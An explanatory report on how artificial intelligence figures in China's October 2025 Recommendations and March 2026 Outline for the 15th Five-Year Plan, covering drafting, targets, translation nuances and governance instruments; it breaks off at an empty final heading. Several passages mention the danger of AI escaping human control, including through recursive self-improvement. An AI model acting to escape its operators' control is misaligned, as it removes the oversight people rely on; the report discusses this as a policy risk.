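# AI in the October 2025 Recommendations for China's 15th Five-Year Plan

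## How China writes a five-year plan, and what the 2021–2025 plan asked of AI

China's leaders set their economic and social priorities in five-year plans. The country has drawn up and carried out fourteen since 1953, according to China Daily's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), and the fifteenth runs from 2026 to 2030. The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction first. In October 2025 its Central Committee, a body of about two hundred leading officials, adopted the Recommendations (建议) for the fifteenth plan. The government expanded these into a full plan, the Outline (纲要), which the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, approved in March 2026. Artificial intelligence features prominently in both documents, mainly through the AI+ Initiative, a national programme to use AI across industry, science, public services and government.

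The early plans were central to a command economy. Today's plans work more as roadmaps, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Preparing for “Changes Unseen in a Century”* (2026), published shortly before the new Outline. In 2006 the leadership changed the Chinese word for "plan" from *jihua* (计划) to *guihua* (规划), which the institute takes as a sign of the move from prescription to guidance.

Some of the guidance is still close to an order. The Chinese government's Outline of the 14th plan for 2021–2025 (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和2035年远景目标纲要*) divides its numerical targets into binding and expected ones. A binding target (约束性指标) comes with a responsible body and a schedule, and officials have to meet it on time. An expected target (预期性指标) depends mainly on companies and markets, while the state supplies favourable policies and laws. The Outline treats industrial development as a whole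 in this second way, so a shortfall in the size of the AI industry would be closer to a missed forecast than to a disobeyed order.

### From Party document to provincial plan

The Recommendations have 15 parts and 61 numbered items, on subjects ranging from grain to the army. They are not a law, but they have political authority because Party members run the ministries, provinces and state companies that have to carry them out. Until 2026, their place in the planning process rested on custom. NPC Observer's *NPC 2026* (2026), an article on a site that follows the Chinese legislature, describes the new National Development Planning Law of 12 March 2026 as the first statute on how China drafts, approves and carries out five-year plans. It is also the first Chinese statute to give detailed roles to Party documents and Party bodies.

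The law's drafters presented it as a record of existing practice. Li Hongzhong, the senior legislator who introduced the bill, told deputies in his speech, *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明* (2026), that the Party leadership had directed every plan since the first and that the practice had matured. Zheng Shanjie, head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning ministry, had put an earlier draft to lawmakers in April 2025. He conceded then that the goals of plans and the policy tools meant to reach them did not always match.

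Under the law, printed in full by Hubei Daily (2026), the State Council (China's cabinet) organises the drafting of the Outline on the basis of the Party's Recommendations. The planning ministry writes it together with other departments. The Party leadership and the State Council review the draft before the State Council submits it to the NPC, along with an assessment of how the previous plan went. Committees and delegations examine the text, and the full NPC votes on it. Halfway through the five years, the State Council must evaluate progress. To change the plan, it needs the Party leadership's consent and then the approval of the NPC's standing committee.

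The Party leadership handles the plan before the government starts writing and again before the legislature sees it. There is little doubt about how the legislature will vote. Before the 2026 session, NPC Observer predicted that deputies would approve every document submitted to them, and they did approve the Outline.

Officials work day to day from plans below the Outline. Ministries write special plans (专项规划) for single fields, and each province writes its own Outline. In the Recommendations, the Communist Party's Central Committee (CPC Central Committee, 2025) ordered the national, local and special plans together. Under the new law, national special plans must follow the national Outline. A province must send its draft to the planning ministry for alignment before its own people's congress approves it. Central government money goes first to the Outline's major tasks and projects. Special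 plans matter for AI because the 14th plan's Outline left them to set the timetables and roadmaps in fields such as science and the digital economy.

Observers differ on how strictly the hierarchy of plans binds lower governments. Zhou Guangquan, a legal scholar and deputy head of the NPC committee that revised the bill, believes the law creates a strict ranking of plans that will curb arbitrary local deviations, according to *Two Sessions*, a briefing by the consultancy China Policy. The Tony Blair Institute emphasises that the centre signals which priorities matter most, and departments and provinces turn them into their own plans. The law gives some support to each view, because it requires lower governments to stay consistent with the national plan but also tells them to adapt to local conditions and bring out local strengths. A province that wants to build an AI industry can cite either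 requirement to justify it.

### Drafting the Recommendations in 2025

Xi (2025), who was in charge of the drafting, gave the most detailed account of it in *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, a speech to the Central Committee that went through the process date by date.

In January 2025 the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, decided that the Central Committee would consider the Recommendations at its fourth plenary session (the Fourth Plenum). Такие recommendations usually come from a fifth plenum. A notice of 22 January invited opinions from selected people inside and outside the Party. Xi Jinping led the drafting group, with four deputies, including the premier, Li Qiang. All five sit on the Politburo's seven-member Standing Committee, so lower-ranking officials did not have to persuade the top leadership to accept the text.

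The group held its first meeting on 11 February. Later that month, six research teams visited 12 provincial-level regions, and central departments began studies of 35 key topics. On 30 April, Xi chaired a meeting in Shanghai with leaders of several provinces. Li Qiang then held three more meetings, one with economists and business representatives, one with scientists and engineers, and one with grassroots representatives. The Party also asked for comments online and received more than three million, which staff condensed into just over 1,500 suggestions.

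On 4 August the leadership circulated a draft within the Party, including to retired senior officials, and consulted the smaller parties that China permits. The drafting group then made 218 changes in response to 452 opinions and suggestions. Over the whole drafting period, the Politburo Standing Committee met three times to revise the text, and the full Politburo met twice. The Fourth Plenum opened on 20 October and adopted the Recommendations on 23 October. They were published on 28 October.

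Xi called this process an example of democracy within the Party and reported unanimous approval from the places and departments consulted. This is a leader's account of his own procedure. He did not sort the 218 changes by subject, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them concerned AI.

He told the Central Committee that the objectives were "primarily qualitative in nature" because the text was a document of overall guidance, and that the figures should come during work on the Outline. For example, the Recommendations call for economic growth to stay "within an appropriate range" but give no percentage. They also set no target for the number of AI users or chips; any such target would come in the Outline. The Recommendations do show the Party's emphasis through the fields it names, their order, the verbs it uses for them, and what it has added or dropped since the previous Recommendations.

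Translations also differ in their verbs. Xinhua, the state news agency, published an English version titled "Recommendations" on 28 October. *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "Proposal" instead and is heavily annotated, because CSET's translation manager found that Xinhua's English glossed over much of the nuance in the Chinese.

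In the last step, the NPC approved the Outline of the 15th plan at its closing meeting on 12 March 2026, with 2,762 deputies present, according to Xinhua's *China's national legislature holds closing meeting of annual session* (2026) on the central government's website. Deputies passed the planning law at the same meeting, so nearly all of the plan's preparation followed the old customs.

### What the 14th plan wanted from AI

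The Outline of the 14th plan was published in March 2021, more than a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, and treats AI mostly as a subject for research and a young industry. It lists AI first among eight frontier fields for major state science and technology projects, followed by quantum information, integrated circuits, life sciences and health, brain science, crop and animal breeding, aerospace, and exploration of the deep earth and deep sea. It also calls for new national laboratories in several fields, including AI. The chapter on the digital economy includes key AI algorithms among the technologies that needed breakthroughs, along with high-end chips, operating systems and sensors. The same chapter lists AI among the emerging digital industries to build up, along with big data, blockchain, cloud computing and cybersecurity, and provides for trials of digital applications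 in transport, logistics, energy and medicine.

None of the Outline's main indicators measured AI on its own. The closest was an expected target for the core industries of the digital economy, such as electronics, telecommunications and software, which were to produce 10 per cent of GDP in 2025, up from 7.8 per cent in 2020. Other targets covered AI along with much else. Spending on research and development was to grow by more than 7 per cent a year, with at least 8 per cent of it going to basic research. Strategic emerging industries, which include information technology, biotechnology, new energy and electric cars, were to exceed 17 per cent of GDP. China could meet or miss all of these targets whatever the quality of its AI sector, so they are a loose test of AI policy.

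The Outline contains little on rules for AI. The government undertook to explore regulatory frameworks for four uses of digital technology (driverless vehicles, online medicine, financial technology and smart delivery) and to improve the related laws and the rules for ethical review. It made no such commitment for AI in general. The only other passage, half a sentence in the section on cybersecurity, calls for faster innovation in AI safety or security technology (人工智能安全技术, where 安全 can mean either).

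That phrase can be translated as "AI safety technology" or "AI security technology" because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both ideas. English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidental harm, such as a medical system that gives a wrong dose, and "security" for protection from attack or from threats to the state. Translators choose between them by context. Three consecutive items of the 2025 Recommendations have *anquan* in their headings. The official English version of Xi's speech uses "national security" for two of them and "public safety" for the third.

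Choosing between "safety" and "security" is easy when the Chinese word follows an adjective such as "national" or "public", but often not when it follows "AI". In the 2021 phrase, the context favours "security", because the words just before it concern research on key cybersecurity technologies and those just after it concern the competitiveness of the cybersecurity industry. The Chinese also allows the translation "AI safety", though the context gives it little support, and a reader who saw only that half-sentence in translation could easily take it for an early commitment to research on keeping AI systems from doing unintended harm.

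### The 2025 milestones of the 2017 AI plan

Targets that concern AI alone are in an earlier document, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan) of 2017. It is separate from the five-year cycle and sets milestones for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2025 milestone falls in the last year of the 14th Five-Year Plan, so it can also be used to measure progress over that period.

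*China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* summarised the plan as aiming for a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan (about 59 billion dollars at the time) and related industries worth more than 5 trillion yuan by 2025. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cited an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for the industry in 2017, so the 400 billion target implied growth to about 26 times that size in eight years. How hard the target was to reach depends heavily on what statisticians count as "core".

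Wang Zhigang, then a senior official at the science ministry, set out the 2025 goals in an interview with Xinhua. China was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory, reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications, and build an AI industry at the high end of global value chains that would be the main force behind industrial upgrading. Because the second goal covers only "some" technologies and applications, a lead in face recognition or drone control would meet it, regardless of China's position in other fields.

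The remaining milestones concern governance and go well beyond anything in the 2021 Outline. By 2025, China was to have an initial system of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policies, as well as the capacity to assess and control AI's *anquan* risks. Here again, *anquan* could refer to dangers from faulty systems, hostile users or threats to the state. The State Council set no measure for either goal. It did not specify whether an initial system of laws meant a general AI statute or a collection of narrower rules, or who would assess the risks. Fair-minded observers could therefore disagree, on the same evidence, about whether China had met these goals by 2025.

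## What the Recommendations say about developing and using AI

Most of the proposals on AI in the October 2025 Recommendations are in item 14, which covers research, computing power, data and the AI+ Initiative. Items 8, 10 and 11 deal with robots, computing networks and chips, item 24 with cooperation abroad, and item 53 with the armed forces. Unlike the 2017 plan, the Recommendations set no dated milestones for AI.

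The Chinese term for AI (人工智能) appears eight times in the Chinese text, with six uses in item 14, one in item 24 and one in item 50, on national security. The Tony Blair Institute found that mentions of AI had quadrupled since the 2020 Recommendations, which would put the earlier figure at about two, and that mentions of self-reliance had almost doubled. Such counts are a rough guide to emphasis, and they depend on the language. AI appears at least ten times in the official English version, the CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025). The translators wrote "embodied artificial intelligence" for a Chinese term that means only "embodied intelligence" (具身智能), and they added "AI" to a closing phrase about empowering every industry. Neither count includes the clauses on chips and on combat forces, which matter a great deal for AI.

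The order of priorities also changed. In 2020 the Party put innovation first and industrial upgrading second, but in 2025 it put industry first. The Tony Blair Institute takes this as a sign that the leadership's attention has moved from building up research to getting material gains from it. The Berlin research institute MERICS called the Fourth Plenum's priorities a "straight continuation" of those set in 2024 and in other recent policy documents. The two judgements are compatible because the Institute compares the priorities with those of 2020, while MERICS compares them with more recent ones. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, points out that the 15th plan is the first since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

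### Item 14: research, computing power and use

Item 14 comes under "Digital China", the programme for digitising the economy and government. It calls for faster innovation in AI and related technologies, breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, and a more efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. It gives no figures for these three inputs and doesn't specify which technologies are "core" or whether companies, universities or state laboratories should make the breakthroughs.

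Item 14 also covers the use of AI. The Central Committee wants the AI+ Initiative in full operation and AI to lead a change in how scientists do research. It also wants people to apply AI in industry, culture, public welfare and "social governance" (社会治理). Item 52 uses this last term for a wide range of work, including neighbourhood services, citizens' hotlines and the settling of disputes. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for MERICS, Rebecca Arcesati writes that the Party has celebrated AI as a help with everything from population ageing to predicting crime and protests. Item 14's wording would cover using AI to improve either hotlines or surveillance systems.

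In official English, the aim of all this is to "gain the edge in AI industrial application", which could describe a modest lead. The Chinese (抢占人工智能产业应用制高点) is more forceful and means that officials should seize the commanding heights of AI's application in industry. A commanding height (制高点) was originally a military term for high ground from which an army controls the land around it, and the verb (抢占) means to grab something before a rival does.

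The same Chinese expression appears in the introduction to the science and technology part of the Recommendations, where the Party wants to seize the commanding heights of scientific and technological development. The CPC Central Committee's translators rendered it there as "achieve a leading position", so someone who reads only the English can't see that the Party used identical language for research and for the application of AI.

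### Chips, computing networks and robots

Item 11, the most strongly worded of the development clauses, calls for "unconventional measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in six fields: integrated circuits, industrial machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on the list, although AI developers depend on two of the fields, chips and basic software. The effort is to cover "entire chains", so designing a chip would not be enough if China still had to import the machines that make it.

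The Central Committee did not explain what an unconventional measure is. *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, a note by the consultancy Trivium China, found clues in Study Times, the journal of the Party's main school for officials. An article there gave foreign examples, including the American and European chips acts, and described their methods as legislation, massive subsidies and localisation requirements. Trivium China concluded that officials should feel free to move faster and use more tools than before, but noted that none of the March 2026 planning documents explicitly calls for a huge new subsidy programme. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government planned up to 500 billion yuan (about 60 billion euros) in additional support for chip companies.

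The Outline of March 2026 repeats the phrase about unconventional measures and adds some methods of organising research. One is to publish a technical problem and let any qualified team bid to solve it. In another, which officials call "horse racing" (赛马), several teams work on the same problem in parallel. The state may also pay for results once they are delivered instead of funding the work in advance. These methods partly explain what the measures will be, but they deal more with how the state will choose research teams than with how much it will spend.

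Item 10 calls for a national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网), which would connect data centres so that users in one region can draw on capacity in another. It says China should build such infrastructure somewhat ahead of demand and use it "intensively and efficiently", but it gives no figure for capacity and does not specify whose chips the data centres should contain. The government later became more cautious about overbuilding, and the Outline changed the Recommendations' "appropriately ahead" (适度超前) to "appropriately ahead, not excessively ahead". The Outline also calls on officials to lower the cost of computing for small companies, to place data centres and green electricity together, and to develop hardware and software that China controls itself.

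Item 8 covers robots under "industries of the future". Embodied AI is one of six fields there that the Party hopes will become new sources of growth, along with quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and 6G. Officials are to explore various technical routes, uses, business models and market rules, and to set up ways of increasing funding and sharing risk. The Party did not commit itself to humanoid robots or any other design. The Outline keeps embodied AI in this group but lists robots separately among the emerging industries, which are expected to grow to scale sooner.

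### Belt and Road cooperation and the armed forces

Item 24, the least detailed of these commitments, names AI as one of six areas for cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade with partner countries. The other five are green development, the digital economy, health, tourism and agriculture. The official English translation refers to launching "new cooperation initiatives" in these areas, but the Chinese phrase means only "new room for cooperation" (合作新空间). For AI, that could mean selling data centres, giving away models or training engineers.

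In the Outline, the government added meteorology and the Beidou satellite navigation system to the list. A separate chapter encourages AI companies to find uses for their products abroad. The Tony Blair Institute argues that if Chinese companies sell affordable models abroad together with cloud services, 5G networks and robots, China could influence how AI develops worldwide even while American models remain stronger.

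The military clause, item 53, never uses the full term for AI. It calls for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and of the means to counter them, and for an "intelligent military system" that makes better use of networks and data. "Intelligent" (智能) is a loose term here, and the clause does not distinguish between drones steered by a remote pilot and drones that pick their own targets. It also does not specify who must approve the use of force, how many such systems the army should have, or what they may cost.

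The Outline repeats item 53 word for word, so five months of further drafting added no detail on weapons. The next chapter, on links between the civilian economy and the military, adds a "green channel" (绿色通道), or fast track, for bringing advanced civilian research into military use. Because companies and universities do much of China's AI research, the fast track may affect military AI more than the general call for intelligent forces does.

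### The AI+ Initiative and its percentages

The AI+ Initiative was already more than a year old when the Central Committee called for its full implementation. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, traces the initiative's growth through the premier's annual reports to the legislature. The 2024 report mentioned the initiative briefly, and the 2025 report added large models, phones and computers with AI functions, and embodied AI. In August 2025, two months before the Fourth Plenum, the State Council published an action plan that included specific numbers.

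According to Arcesati's summary of the action plan, AI devices, agents and applications should reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and should be everywhere by 2035. (An agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) The 15th plan also ends in 2030, but the Recommendations contain neither percentage.

Both the numerator and the denominator of this penetration rate are uncertain. The numerator combines three different things. Someone buys a phone with an AI chip once, while an agent is a service that a company may use every minute or never. The denominator could be people, households, companies or devices sold. Suppose 70 out of 100 companies in a town pay for an AI assistant, but staff in only ten of them use it every day. The town's rate is 70 per cent if officials count subscriptions and 10 per cent if they count daily use. If AI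 phones count, the rate will rise as people replace their old phones, even if they never use the AI functions.

The target also changes as people repeat it. The AI Track's *China Announces Five-Year Plan Focused on AI and High-Tech Growth*, a news summary, describes it as integrating AI into 90 per cent of China's economy. That is a much larger claim than the target itself, because 90 per cent of companies could use an AI tool while AI affected only a small part of what they produce.

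Arcesati reads the percentages as aspirations that signal to Party officials and companies where the centre expects them to direct their efforts. This reading fits the evidence well. To hold officials to a number, a government would need an agreed way of calculating it, and the running text of the Outline omits the two percentages. Signals can still have large effects, and Arcesati reports that even local governments short of cash have joined the AI+ campaign. She suggests that output per worker in each industry is a better measure of success than the number of robots in use, since a factory can install robots without becoming more productive.

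### Diffusion or the frontier?

Foreign analysts often conclude that China has chosen diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, over a race with the United States to build the most advanced models. The Tony Blair Institute says in its paper's summary that Beijing is "rejecting a US-style frontier 'race'" in favour of deployment at scale, but the body of the paper makes the weaker claim that Beijing puts as much emphasis on deployment as on frontier models. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* is closer to the weaker claim, describing the plan as favouring broad practical use over an exclusive focus on frontier innovation.

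There is good evidence that the Recommendations emphasise using AI. The only programme devoted to AI that they name, AI+, is about putting it to use. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* also describes the 15th plan as focused on the productive use of AI, a shift from the 14th plan's focus on research.

The documents also call for frontier AI research, which makes it harder to argue that Beijing has turned away from it. Item 14 calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies before it mentions AI+, and the Party wants the commanding heights of science as well as of application. The Outline goes further, putting AI first among the frontier fields for strategic research, ahead of quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. It calls for better model architectures and more efficient ways to train and run models, and it encourages work on multimodal AI (which handles images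 and sound as well as text), agents, and swarms of cooperating machines. It also directs officials to assess the case for building very large AI computing clusters. Companies need such clusters to train frontier models, but can also use them to serve millions of ordinary users.

In the Outline, the government undertakes to explore paths for developing 通用人工智能. Many foreign readers noticed this phrase, which has no counterpart in the Recommendations. It can mean "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual English name for a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks, or the more modest "general AI" or "general-purpose AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* gives both "artificial general intelligence" and "general artificial intelligence" as possible translations, and warns that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the connotations of "AGI".

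The context gives some support to both translations. The next sentence of the Outline uses the same adjective (通用) to distinguish "general-purpose" large models from models made for a single industry, which supports the more modest translation, "general-purpose AI". But general-purpose models already exist in China, and a government has little reason to explore paths to something it already has, which favours "AGI".

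Even on the more ambitious translation, the commitment is small. Trivium China reads "explore" as a hedge and thinks Beijing may doubt that making current models larger is the only route to more general abilities, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. The following sentence, on developing general and specialised models side by side, suggests a similar unwillingness to bet on one approach. China's planners want both widespread use now and a place at the frontier. How the state divides money and scarce chips between the two would show which matters more to them, but neither document gives that division.

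### AI in the Outline and in 2026

The sentence on AI+ passed from the October Recommendations into the March Outline almost unchanged, including its reference to the commanding heights, with one notable edit. The Recommendations called for AI to "lead" a change in how scientists do research. The Outline's AI+ sentence drops this more ambitious phrase and lists scientific and technological innovation as the first of five fields in which to apply AI. Elsewhere, the Outline is more specific than the Recommendations, referring to the effects of "AI and other new technologies" on employment rather than just "new technologies".

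The Outline adds a longer list of tasks to this sentence. The government plans national centres for AI innovation and sites where developers can test applications before general release. It names six areas for high-quality datasets (energy, transport, manufacturing, education, health and finance) and promises a system for the reasonable use of training data. Trivium China considers this promise important because the Chinese state holds much data that private companies cannot easily obtain. The government also plans to use AI to help with teaching, diagnosis and care for the elderly. The Outline says government offices may use large models too, but "safely, prudently and in an orderly way" (安全稳妥有序). It does not attach this caution to their use in factories.

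Published counts of AI mentions in the Outline vary widely. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* counted 30, which matches the number of times the Chinese term appears in the running text. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)* reported more than 50 in the draft given to delegates, and The AI Track gave 52, compared with 11 in the 2021 plan. The most likely reason for the gap is that the Outline also has boxes listing major projects, which appear in Euclera's English translation but not in every Chinese copy. Differences between the draft and the final text may also contribute, as may the treatment of related terms such as "embodied intelligence". A sound comparison between plans requires counting the same term in the same parts of both. By any of these counts, the Outline mentions AI far more often than the 2021 plan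 did.

Implementation in 2026 has so far consisted largely of subsidies, funds and what MERICS calls a "months-long cascade" of regional and sectoral plans. The premier's report of March 2026 called for faster adoption of AI agents and promised support for open-source developers, whose models anyone can download and adapt. According to Trivium China, the government also extended the year's consumer goods subsidies to AI-powered devices. These subsidies would directly raise the penetration rate for devices. By June, there was a state-backed venture capital fund of 1 trillion yuan for AI, robotics and other emerging technologies, according to *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026). Item 8 had called for this kind of funding but did not specify an amount.

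Zheng Shanjie, the head of the planning ministry, gave the largest figure. At a press conference during the legislature's March session, he cited a projection that the output of AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. This is twice the 2017 plan's target of 5 trillion yuan for related industries by 2025. Both figures depend on what officials class as "related". They could count the full price of an electric car with driving software or only the value of the software, and with enough cars that choice alone could determine whether China reaches 10 trillion yuan.

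## What the Recommendations say about governing AI

Item 14 covers AI governance in one sentence of 28 Chinese characters, directly after the call for AI to empower every industry. In the official English version, the CPC Central Committee wants China to "strengthen governance over AI" and to refine the relevant laws and regulations (法律法规), policies and systems (政策制度), application standards (应用规范) and ethical codes (伦理准则).

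"Refine" (完善) means to improve what already exists, so the sentence doesn't commit China to a general AI law. Lawmakers could satisfy it by adding a paragraph on AI to an older statute.

### How binding each instrument is

Laws and regulations have the most force. The legislature passes laws, the State Council issues regulations, and ministries add rules, which can carry fines. But an article in a law can be little more than a statement of intent. On 28 October 2025, the day Xinhua published the Recommendations, lawmakers revised the Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the state promises in this article to support AI research, better ethics guidelines and closer monitoring of risks, but developers get no new duties. (Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, also published *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.)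 The plenum had ended five days earlier, so work on the revision almost certainly began before the Central Committee adopted item 14.

Policies, such as the AI+ action plan, mainly instruct officials. A province that ignores one may have to answer to the central government. Companies usually break no law by ignoring one, though they may miss out on subsidies and contracts. The term paired with policies, "systems" (制度), covers standing procedures, some of which are compulsory. For example, companies must register certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's main internet and AI regulator.

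The Chinese term for "application standards" is looser than the English. *Guifan* (规范) can mean any norm for how people use a technology, while the usual word for a formal technical standard is *biaozhun* (标准). In practice, many of these norms take the form of technical standards. Most Chinese national standards are voluntary, but a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid if regulators use it to judge products. In the Outline, the government also plans to make more national standards mandatory.

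TC260, a committee under the CAC, does much of the work on AI standards. It publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI risks and ways of reducing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that version 2.0 of the framework was not binding but could preview later standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has not rushed to issue binding rules since those on generative AI, and that it keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates.

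In August 2026 Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry, said China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). That total does not show how many of the standards are binding on companies.

Ethical codes are formally the weakest of the four, because breaking a code does not in itself lead to a fine. They matter more where a university or company needs an ethics committee's approval before a project can go ahead. Xin reported that several cities were organising AI ethics reviews and related services. The government can therefore carry out much of item 14 without creating new legal duties.

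### National security, jobs and science

Item 50, on national security, names AI as one of ten emerging fields in which China should build up its security capacity. The others include data, biology, nuclear energy, outer space and the polar regions. The same item puts political security first. The Outline says this involves protecting the regime, the political system and official ideology, and cracking down on infiltration, sabotage, subversion and separatism by hostile forces.

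A foreign campaign that used AI to spread propaganda against the Party would clearly fall under item 50, as would the theft of a Chinese model or an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. An AI system that escaped its operators' control could also count as a threat to national security, but nothing in the item refers to that danger.

Some evidence suggests that writers on Chinese security were thinking about loss of control over AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* described growing attention to AI safety in national security planning in early 2025. It cited an essay calling for "safe, reliable and controllable" technology and took the phrase as a hint of concern about loss of control. This is weak evidence about item 50, because the phrase is a common slogan and "controllable" can also mean independent of foreign suppliers.

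Building security capacity in AI could also mean using AI for security work. In the Outline, the government plans to use AI for early warning, command decisions and rapid response. The Outline repeats the call for security capacity in emerging fields but omits the list of ten fields, so its chapter on the national security system does not mention AI.

In Item 37, on jobs, the Central Committee wants better assessment, monitoring and early warning of effects on employment, and a coordinated response to "external changes and emerging technologies". That would cover call-centre staff replaced by chatbots, but also factory workers laid off because of foreign tariffs. In the Outline, which names AI in this clause, the government also promises to assess how major policies and projects affect employment and to improve its means of averting mass unemployment. It wants to strengthen AI's "job-creation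 effects" too, as translated in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The newsletter found that employment was a recurring concern in the Outline and noted that officials had announced a separate policy document on AI and jobs earlier in 2026.

The Outline sets a target of less than 5.5 per cent for urban unemployment, but this rate is a poor way to detect the effects of AI. If AI eliminated most jobs in translation while restaurants and delivery firms hired more people, the national rate might not change.

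Item 12 calls for stronger rule of law, ethics, integrity and security in science and technology, again without naming AI. The clause covers faked results, experiments on people without their consent and unsafe laboratories, and could also cover a research group that trained a model to design dangerous viruses.

China's AI rules might not cover that research group, because they apply mainly to companies that provide AI services. In a *Science* article summarised by Concordia AI, Chinese legal and industry experts, including Alibaba and DeepSeek staff, explained that the rules exempt scientific research and the open release of models. They recommended more caution with frontier models because misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks". Item 12 is the clause best suited to covering such work before release, but it contains no procedure for doing so. The Outline repeats the sentence unchanged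 at the end of a section on evaluating and rewarding scientists.

### What the Central Committee left out

None of the 61 items mentions the loss of human control over AI or any other specific danger from the most advanced models. Nor did the Central Committee call for a comprehensive AI law, put a particular body in charge of AI governance or set a deadline for any of this work.

The Recommendations may say little about AI governance because they cover the policy of an entire country and give most subjects only a sentence or two. The platform economy, which includes some of China's largest companies, gets one sentence, immediately after AI governance. This broad scope is a good explanation for why the text names no body responsible for AI governance, since it rarely assigns tasks to particular ministries.

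Lack of space accounts less well for the missing risks and dates, and it can't be the whole explanation. The Chinese for "loss of control" (失控) is two characters long. Item 50 names property, local government debt and small financial institutions as sources of risk, and the Recommendations give dates for military modernisation (2027) and for the peak in carbon emissions (before 2030).

Officials had also heard of the danger of losing control of AI. TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework in September 2025, a month before the plenum. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described the framework's core objective as keeping AI under human control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported from the World AI Conference in Shanghai that Zheng Nanning, the expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that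 humans could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

After the plenum, a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, discussed loss of control and risks to "even human survival", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the report, so it does not represent government policy. The drafters of the Recommendations probably knew of such warnings and either gave them lower priority or left them to technical bodies.

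### From Xi's April 2025 remarks to the Outline

The governance sentence in item 14 goes back to a Politburo study session in April 2025. At these sessions an expert lectures China's leaders, and Xi then says what he wants done. According to the official Chinese account, Xi told officials to speed up work on the same four instruments, in the same order. He also asked for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. In October the Central Committee kept the four instruments but left out the call to speed up and the three safeguards.

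Work on the safeguards had already started. On 22 September 2025, TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, which Concordia AI linked to Xi's request. The guidelines cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. They grade incidents on four levels, and the highest includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Under the guidelines, companies should set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models and report significant incidents to regulators. In an emergency, they may have to suspend a service or retrain a model. The guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention loss of control.

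The government's March 2026 Outline repeats the four instruments but changes "relevant" laws and regulations to those "in the field of AI". It also restores the missing safeguards, calling for a risk control system that covers monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

Its other measures differ in how firmly the government commits itself to them:

- Officials are to improve (健全) algorithm registration, transparency management and security assessments, all of which build on existing practice.
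- They are to promote the establishment (推动建立) of risk management over the whole life cycle of an AI system, from development to use.
- They are only to explore (探索) rules on who owns what AI produces and on how developers, operators and users share responsibility. A patient whom a faulty diagnostic program had harmed could not learn from the Outline whom to sue.

The Outline also calls for a system to evaluate what models can do, and for regulators to manage uses of technology by grade. Both grading and life-cycle management appeared in version 2.0 of TC260's framework, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The framework has five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. Most of the detail in the Outline thus came from Xi's April remarks and TC260's work, and the government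 put it under the Party instruction in Item 14.

Item 8 had a more direct effect. In it, the Central Committee asked for new ways to regulate the industries of the future. The Outline names two, sandbox regulation and trigger-based regulation. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains both in DigiChina's forum. In a sandbox, regulators let companies test a product within set limits, for example by running driverless taxis in one part of a city. Under trigger-based regulation, they let a technology spread, then step in quickly when concrete risks emerge. Zhang believes China has taken the second approach to generative AI and warns that sharp swings in regulation can frighten investors.

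Waiting for a trigger makes sense for harms that people can see and reverse, such as a wave of deepfake fraud. It offers much less protection against loss of control, because regulators might not notice the problem until they could no longer stop it.

The Outline also covers international AI governance, on which the Recommendations have no specific clause. The government wants a framework with broad international participation, and support for developing countries that are building their own AI capacity. Concordia AI sees no significant change in China's position. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi repeated the proposal at a summit in South Korea about a week after the plenum.

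### Two readings of the Outline

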